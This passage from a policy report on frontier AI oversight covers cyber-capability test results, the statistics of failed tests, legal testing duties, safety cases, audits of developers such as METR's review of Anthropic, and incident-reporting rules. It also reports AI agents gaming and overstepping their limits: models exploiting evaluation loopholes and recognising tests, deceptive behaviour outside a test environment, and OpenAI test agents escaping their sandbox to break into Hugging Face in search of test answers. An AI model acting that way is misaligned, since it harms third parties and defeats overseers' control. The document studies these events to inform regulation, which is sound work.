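| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

About a month after the Cooling Tower result, a model with the same name as the one first tested overturned it. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that Anthropic had given the institute a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model. Epoch AI adds that some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the earlier version.

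The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones would, by itself, be weak evidence that the newer version is better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The new success on Cooling Tower and the newer version's results on other tasks make it more likely that the improvement is real.

The Zero Energy difference is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." In July, it might have been accurate to say that OpenAI's latest model could not take over such a network, but that would have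 been a poor guide to the company's models four months later.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence of safety

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full ability. They can give the model better tools, clearer instructions or more tokens. No model the institute tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so a tester who stopped each run after 10 million might have recorded 12 failures.

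The institute also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The estimate is roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a token limit that made little difference to older models' results can substantially understate what newer models can do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models on the institute's first two ranges, found no point at which extra tokens stopped helping.

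Extra tokens don't improve results on every task. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. The institute suspects that more computation helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming and hacking. Testers therefore need to raise the budget until the score stops improving, instead of choosing one limit for every subject.

A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections of Cooling Tower, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

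Even with good elicitation, a small number of attempts leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate still compatible with no successes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 attempts, that is about 6%. An attacker may be able to try repeatedly, so the last column applies the highest plausible rate to someone who makes 20 attempts.

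| Test attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | More than 99% |
| 50 | 6% | 70% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. They apply only to attempts under the same conditions as the test, so a thousand failures with poor tools don't rule out success with good ones. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. They increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

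Successes also need checking, because models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations, as Bengio and colleagues note. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file, for example, hasn't shown that it can hack. A tester can usually tell whether this happened by reading the record of what the model did. After a failure, the tester can see from the record what the model tried, but not what it might have managed with a better setup.

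### What a legal testing duty must specify

If a law only requires developers to "test for dangerous cyber capability," a developer could comply by running ten short tests on an early version of a model. To prevent this, the law or an agency's rules would have to specify details such as the number and length of the tests and which version of the model to test.

Tests run shortly before release can inform the release decision, but they come too late for risks inside the company, where staff may already have been using the model on sensitive systems. Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI published its own report on the model's abilities and safeguards on 17 November. A duty to test should therefore apply before broad internal use and again before release. A small team would still need earlier access, in an isolated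 environment, to run the tests.

The developer must also state which version it tested. Requiring a full test of every checkpoint would be impractical, since a developer may save hundreds of them during training. The law could instead require a full test of the version that staff or customers will use, and a shorter test after later changes to check whether the result still holds.

Rules on effort should cover the number of attempts, the budget for each and the tools available to the model. To rule out a success rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a developer needs 59 attempts without a success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, those attempts would cost about $10,000. Failed runs may cost more, because they often continue until the budget runs out, but even ten times that total would be small for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Trials with human novices are much more expensive,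 so a regulator might require them only when cheaper tests can't rule out a danger.

Developers should test a model with its safeguards off, to measure what someone could do after stealing it or defeating its filters, and again with them on, to measure how much protection the filters provide. Tests without safeguards can be dangerous, particularly if the model can reach the internet. In one cyber evaluation, the AI Security Institute intentionally allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters. It saw autonomous and deceptive behaviour outside the test environment and had to notify GitHub, a software platform that the evaluation had reached. A requirement to test therefore also needs rules on containment.

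The developer should publish enough for readers to interpret the result, including the version, the number of attempts, the budget, the safeguards in place and any mistakes. The institute's disclosure of the router mistake is a good example, because without it readers would have misunderstood where the models started. Developers can publish this information without revealing working attack methods.

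Finally, the law must specify when to test again. A new version or a new set of tools should trigger a test. Existing models should also be retested periodically, because testers learn to get more out of them. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year, and later models exceeded the trend. Annual tests would therefore be too infrequent for cyber capability. The tests also need updating. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, because tests on undefended networks may soon be too easy to be informative.

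### What the EU and California require

The EU's code of practice covers more of these details than California's SB 53, although neither sets a minimum number of attempts.

| Question | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| When must the developer test? | Full assessment before the model goes on the market, with lighter tests at points during development that the developer chooses | No fixed time; the developer describes how it reviews risks before release or extensive internal use |
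| Which version? | A new assessment when changes could undermine the previous one | A report for each new or substantially modified model; the developer explains what it considers substantial |
| How much effort? | Elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could achieve; no fixed number of attempts or tokens | Not specified |
| Which safeguards are off? | Testers should have access to versions with few safeguards, where appropriate | Not specified |
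| What does the developer publish? | A summary where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk; the full report goes to the AI Office | A summary of its risk assessments and their results |
| When must it test again? | At least every six months it must update its report on its most capable models, with exceptions | No interval specified |

Under the code, the AI Office could object that ten short attempts don't match what a realistic attacker would do. In California, the same test could be enough if the developer hadn't committed to better testing in its framework, and the developer might leave the number of attempts out of its published summary.

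The European rules are weaker on internal use. Under the code, developers should assess a model during development, but the main deadline is tied to putting the model on the market, so a developer could use a powerful model internally before completing the full assessment.

### How a safety case joins test results to a decision

To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to reason from its test results, and a safety case sets out that reasoning. It states a specific claim, lists the ways the claim could be false, and gives evidence against each of them.

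Suppose a developer wants to show that customers can't use its model to take over a well-defended company network. The developer reports 300 failed attempts, made with safeguards off and a budget large enough that the model had stopped making progress. It must also argue in writing that the simulated network was no harder than real ones, that attackers won't have much better tools than the testers had, and that the model was trying to succeed. A reviewer who doubts one of these points can ask for more evidence on it. Without the written argument, the reviewer would have only the number of failures and might not notice the assumptions.

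This is an inability argument, in which the developer claims the model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. OpenAI might have been able to make that argument about GPT-5.6 Sol and hardened networks, but it can't for GPT-6.2 Astra. Biology has a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

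Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause a harm, it has to show that its safeguards will prevent the harm. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that use tricks to obtain forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the average doesn't show how the remaining 8.5% is distributed across the tricks. The failures could be occasional lapses spread across many tricks, in which case an attacker who needs dozens of answers would usually be stopped. Or a few tricks could work every time, and an attacker who found one could complete the job. The safety case therefore needs to include the results for each trick as well as the average.

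The argument also has to cover people who don't face the normal filters. OpenAI gives approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals, so for them the argument depends on vetting and monitoring. Neither would help if thieves took the weights, so the developer would also need evidence that its security could keep them out. It would need to show that its internal controls work for its own staff and for the model acting without instructions. The Zero Energy results can't support any of these claims, because the institute tested the models' abilities with the safeguards off.

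The developer must then estimate how much danger remains and explain why it is acceptable. It should also state in advance what would invalidate the safety case, such as a trick that reliably defeats the filters or a theft of the weights, and how it would respond. If someone discovers such a trick, the developer might restrict access within hours and restore it only after new tests. It can't recall stolen copies of the weights, so it has to establish that its security is adequate before it trains the model.

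## What does an audit examine, and who should carry it out?

An audit covers the claims in a safety case that concern the company more than the model. For example, a developer may argue that thieves can't get the weights because only 30 engineers can copy them. Someone has to read the access records to check this, because no test of the model will show whether it is true. An audit also covers the tests themselves, because a developer may have run fewer than it reported or left out a bad result.

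### Auditing a company and testing a model

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, would have auditors examine a developer's software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. It warns against judging a whole company from one part of it. A model can pass every test while its developer protects the weights poorly, or uses a stronger unreleased model for its own research without oversight.

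| Developer's claim | What a test of the model can show | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| The filters block 95% of requests for help with a weapon | Whether they block that share of the requests tried | Whether the developer reported every test and tested the version customers get |
| Only 30 engineers can copy the weights | Nothing | Access records, and whether an unapproved account can copy the weights |
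| Monitors catch dangerous behaviour inside the company | Whether the model behaves badly in the test | Whether the monitors cover all internal work and catch planted examples |
| A safety committee can delay a release | Nothing | Minutes, past decisions and private interviews with members |

Outsiders have already tested internal monitors in this way. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified the repairs.

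Brundage and colleagues list some risks that the state laws don't cover. Their list includes social harms such as addiction to AI, as well as misuse, misbehaving models and poor security. The yearly audit in Illinois would probably leave out the social harms, since it checks compliance with an Act about catastrophic risk.

### One audit from start to finish

A hypothetical developer's framework contains three promises: a trial with 100 novices before each release, a limit of 30 engineers who can copy the weights, and a safety committee with the power to delay a launch. The auditor and whoever commissioned the audit first agree on its scope, which is the period, models and promises it will cover. If they include only released models, the audit will not cover a powerful model that staff have used internally since the spring.

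The auditor then needs a standard to judge the developer against, which could be the developer's own framework, the law or the industry's best practice. The choice can decide the result. If a developer promised to run a trial with 100 novices and did so, it has kept to its framework, even if most experts now think 100 is too few.

The auditor next checks who has had access to the model's weights, and who selects the records matters a great deal. Suppose people opened or copied the weights 5,000 times last year, and in 2% of those cases the person wasn't on the approved list. An auditor who checks 150 entries at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.98^150). If the developer picks the 150 entries, the auditor may well find none.

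A signed statement from the head of security is weak evidence that a model's weights are secure. The access log is stronger evidence, and a failed attempt to copy the weights from an unapproved account is stronger still. To find out whether the safety committee has any power, the auditor would read its minutes and talk to its members without managers present. Those conversations depend on staff feeling free to speak, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made that less likely.

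Auditors should distinguish in their reports between a wrong conclusion and a badly supported one. METR (2026) did this in its May review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR found too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

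A developer should be able to correct factual errors in an audit report before publication, but not influence its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, and giving the public a summary or a redacted version. Redaction is safer when the auditor has seen both versions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft with and without redactions so METR could compare them.

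The published findings also need an expiry condition. If the developer gives 50 more engineers access to the weights in March, readers can no longer rely on a January finding about the limit of 30 people with access.

### How much can an auditor take on trust?

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels and check more for themselves at the higher ones.

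| Level | What the auditor can assess | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
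| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, and the auditor can also rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Higher levels need deeper access, which can include the model's internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and interviews. An AAL-1 auditor of the invented developer might test the released model and read documents the company supplies. An AAL-2 auditor would probably want to draw its own sample from the access log and interview the safety committee.

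Ruling out deception is much harder, because the auditor must know that the records are complete. A developer that had secretly trained another model could leave it out of every record it gave the auditor. To find that model, the auditor would have to account for the company's chips, electricity and cloud bills. Nobody can yet do this reliably when a company is trying to cheat.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

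In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic.

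The METR project ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and looked at training compute, staffing data and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds employee surveys to this list. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

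METR's access was extensive but limited. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the evidence is consistent with a wide range of rates.

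| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of the acceleration | About 2 times; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have been a surprise |
| Growth in Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
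| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, a judgement with substantial uncertainty |

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate of their own speedup. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount.

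METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private accounts may be its most useful contribution for a regulator. Under Anthropic's framework, the threshold for automated research is crossed when the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly a major cause. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

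A reader of the August report would have thought Anthropic was safely below its threshold, although the private version left real doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

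### How far can a reader rely on METR's findings?

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

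METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This protection is valuable because readers know where evidence is missing, but they still can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

A British House of Commons committee asked for the omitted material in late November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote back and refused to provide it. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and added that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

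Anthropic's agreement adds only a little to METR's own credibility. Anthropic had some reason to dispute METR's account, because it had earlier given the public a more reassuring one. But a company that is calling for a coordinated slowdown can also use evidence of rapid acceleration, and investors may not mind hearing that its products are improving twice as fast.

Readers can be reasonably confident that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on tasks with clear answers, because outsiders can check part of that trend by running the released models on public benchmarks. The 80% share deserves much less confidence, because it is METR's subjective estimate and some of the evidence behind it is secret. The findings also don't establish that Anthropic is doing all its research twice as fast. AP (2026) introduced them by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice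 as quickly as a year earlier, a summary that leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Anthropic also halted METR's check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. The assessment therefore doesn't verify Anthropic's claim that it spent 6% of its research compute on safety in one week of July. Under a statutory audit, the developer shouldn't be able to withdraw a question once the auditor has started on it.

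The acceleration study was closer to research than to an audit, because METR was estimating a quantity and had no standard to hold Anthropic to. METR's review of the risk report was more like an audit, because it compared Anthropic's public claims with the evidence and with a threshold the company had set. A regulator would want both kinds of work.

### Who would choose and pay the auditors?

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. American legislators have so far come up with several arrangements for them.

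| Law or proposal | What it would do | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Require an independent audit every year, from 2028 | The developer | The developer, which has to retain the auditor |
| California, SB 813 | Set standards for voluntary audits and designate expert auditors | The company that wants an audit | Normally the same company |
| California, AB 1405 | Create a register of AI auditors | The register does not assign auditors | The register does not change who pays |
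| California, AB 1 | Place embedded evaluators inside large developers | The state | Not specified in the bill's published summary |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Require an assessment of catastrophic risks every four months | The developer | The developer, which has to hire the evaluator |

Of these audit requirements, only Illinois's is both enacted and compulsory for developers. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, says the audit covers developers' safety practices, so it is an audit of a company. An auditor could do much of it by comparing documents with the Act's requirements. The audit will be more informative if the developer must also show the auditor its test records, and if someone outside the company reads the full report.

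SB 813 focuses more on building a profession of AI auditors. The June 2026 version would create a seven-member commission (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Two members would come from AI businesses, and the others would include an academic, representatives of workers and civil society, the attorney general and the head of the state's accountancy board. The commission would write the standards and the criteria for independent verification organisations, which are auditors able to judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. The state's Business and Consumer Services Agency would designate the auditors that qualify.

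The June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405, the bill to create the register, also became law. An auditor could lose its registration for misrepresenting facts, keeping poor records or having a conflict of interest. A developer has less to fear, because the bill created no liability merely for failing to meet one of the commission's standards. Audits under SB 813 are also voluntary, so a developer can decline an audit or negotiate how much the auditor sees and who reads the results.

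AB 1 is the only one of the five that takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. In her summary of the bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says the state would assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers. They could follow a model through training and internal use instead of arriving once a year. The summary doesn't specify what they could see, who would pay them or who would read their reports. Those details will largely determine whether they could do more than METR did at Anthropic.

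The Massachusetts proposal has put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Its schedule of assessments every four months suits the pace of change in AI capabilities better than the Illinois audit schedule does. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by about 80% between assessments. A company's decision-making changes more slowly, so a full review of it every four months would be excessive.

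Anthropic's own proposal, from June 2026, is more specific about access. An evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would publish a review covering the quality of the evidence, whether the redactions were justified and any disagreement with the main conclusions. But the proposal would keep confidential proprietary details such as a model's size, cost and architecture, so it would probably have allowed many of the redactions in the November assessment.

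### Why it matters who hires the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for work has a reason to go easy on it. With invented numbers, suppose an auditing firm expects $10 million of future business from a developer and thinks a critical report would carry a 40% chance of losing it. Honesty then costs the firm $4 million on average. If a soft report has a 5% chance of coming to light and would cost the firm $20 million in fines and lost reputation, going soft costs only $1 million. Honest reporting pays only if:

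chance of exposure × cost of exposure > chance of losing the client × value of the client

A regulator can change an audit firm's incentives in two ways. If it assigns the auditors, the firm no longer loses its client by writing a critical report. If it rechecks enough of the work to raise the chance of exposing a dishonest report to 25%, the firm's expected loss from such a report rises to $5 million, and honesty becomes the more profitable choice even when the developer still hires the auditor.

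The problem is worse when auditors also sell other services to the companies they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress then restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited.

METR took no fee from Anthropic, but it still had conflicts of interest. It acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. One member of the team also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. The disclosure and the review were good practice, but a legal waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have examined would be a stronger protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends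 one for moves in both directions.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges also points out that METR has no authority over Anthropic beyond what Anthropic chooses to give it.

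METR's lack of authority is a more serious problem than its social ties to Anthropic. Anthropic decided what METR could publish and ended one line of inquiry, and an evaluator with no ties to the company could not have prevented either. Social ties are common in a small field, and METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that they haven't silenced it.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

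Economists working with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they examine (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Highly polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator.

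The researchers took 473 factories and randomly put about half into a new system for two years. Factories in the other half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made several changes at once:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
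- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which would be very unlikely if the auditors had measured honestly.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. Some of them also worked under the old system at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditors' reports under both, which suggests that the new system caused it.

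The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other half, a moderate drop that came mostly from the worst polluters. These factories had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Better audits probably would have achieved less if the regulator had ignored them.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A legislature that copied the random assignment but not the central pool or the repeat measurements might not get the same result.

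### What carries over to AI

The lesson about payment probably transfers best. A state could charge every large developer a fee and pay the auditors from the pooled money, so that a harsh report would not affect an auditor's income. The arrangement requires little technical knowledge and would work even if only three organisations were qualified.

Random assignment would be harder. Brookings estimated that only about five to eight companies fall under California's SB 53. With three auditors and six developers, for example, each auditor would have two developers at a time and return to the same ones every few years. The auditors and developers would all know each other, and an auditor might still avoid offending a possible future employer. The state would also have to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, which could leave only one candidate for some developers. Even so, random assignment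 would prevent developers from choosing lenient auditors.

Repeat checks are valuable, but only part of an AI audit can be rechecked the way a chimney's emissions can be remeasured. A second team could recount the participants in a trial, search the access log again or rerun a cyber test. It couldn't settle whether a model gives novices "significant" help in the same way, because two honest experts might disagree. The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit to measure against, and there are few such limits for frontier AI.

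With hundreds of factories, the regulator could tolerate some wrong reports and still reduce total pollution. But a wrong report about one leading AI developer could affect a large share of the industry's risk, so a regulator might want two teams to examine the hardest questions separately.

### Cost, expertise, secrecy and false assurance

Outside audits would cost large developers a small share of their revenue, though developers can reasonably complain about the expense. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Even at $1 million per person-year, that comes to about $500,000, or 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the state laws treat as large. A full audit would cover many more subjects, but at ten times the price it would take about 1%. The larger burden may be the time the developer's own researchers spend explaining their work and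 finding records.

Qualified auditors are harder to find than funding. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If eight developers each needed three assessments a year on the scale of METR's, the work would take about 13 people full time for one risk, or about 50 for four. That number is manageable, but developers want to hire the same people and can usually pay more. Waiting periods protect auditors' independence but make the job less attractive. Auditors could share specialists, and *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests accrediting auditors at several levels, so someone qualified to inspect security records wouldn't need to be an expert in biology.

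Companies also worry about leaks. Each outsider with access is another possible route for spies and thieves, and a non-profit may have weaker security than the developer it audits. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through a server that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

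A developer can reduce this danger by letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on its premises without taking copies away. Companies already give financial auditors and security testers confidential information under strict terms. Anthropic's policy lets at least 200 of its employees see its unredacted risk reports, so letting three vetted outsiders read them in the same offices would increase the risk only slightly. Anthropic may be right that publishing some methods would help its rivals. That would justify keeping the details from the public, but it is a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator that can protect secrets.

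False assurance is the hardest problem to fix. A favourable report from a respected evaluator can make a company look safer than anyone knows it to be, particularly if readers overlook the limits on the evaluator's access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of auditing lags behind the discussion of it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced model might try to escape human control, so auditors have no accepted standard to apply. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that researchers can develop such standards openly.

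Even without a settled science of risk, auditors can check many facts, including whether the developer ran the tests it reported and whether the monitors were switched on. They should report those facts separately from their opinion about the danger, and state the level of assurance and anything the company refused to show them. A regulator could then act on a missing test without deciding whether it agrees with the auditor's overall judgement.

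Cotra's proposal conflicts with the secrecy Anthropic wants, because researchers would most need to see the redacted evidence. A second evaluator could partly resolve this by independently studying the same unredacted material and publishing only its estimates and how far they differed from METR's. This would test METR's judgement without telling Anthropic's rivals how to move faster.

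## What must developers report to the authorities, and how fast?

An auditor may examine a developer only once a year, but a model can break out of its test environment between audits. Frontier AI laws therefore also require developers to report to officials themselves. Developers must report certain incidents soon after they happen. Some also send routine reports, such as compute estimates to the European Commission and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use to California.

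Officials can use an incident report to respond to the event and to warn other companies. If three developers report that models escaped through the same software, an official who reads all three can alert everyone else who uses it. Routine reports can reveal a danger before anything goes wrong. For example, a summary might show that staff use an unreleased model on sensitive systems and that monitoring covers only half of that work.

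Under California's SB 53, the governor's emergency services office (Cal OES) must review developers' incident reports. It can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but the Act doesn't let it order a developer to fix the problem.

### Which incidents count

The statute, in AGORA's copy, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
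- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Only deception can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. In response to opponents, legislators limited some of the other categories to cases of actual harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). As a result, if someone stole a frontier model's weights, its developer would not have to tell Cal OES until somebody was hurt.

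New York uses California's definition, and Illinois's is closely modelled on it. The EU's AI Act has a broader list of serious incidents, including serious harm to property, the environment or people's fundamental rights.

| Law | Deadline for an ordinary report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
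| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Gluck explains that in New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay its report by keeping an investigation open. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

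The European code sets a separate deadline for each kind of harm, starting when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

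The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting in stages lets officials learn of a problem quickly without requiring a full explanation in the first few days.

California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about them. It may be hard to make the annual report both anonymous and useful, because SB 53's heaviest duties cover so few companies. If only one incident occurs in a year, readers may guess which company was involved, or Cal OES may remove so much detail that other developers learn nothing from the report.

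### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes the events in a technical report. The company was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet through a flaw in a service for downloading software. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test and went looking for them.

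The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories, using login credentials that other people had exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software. An internal research model, never intended for release, carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack.

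Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The Record reports that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side on 19 July, linked it to the breach the next day, told Hugging Face, and made its role public on 21 July.

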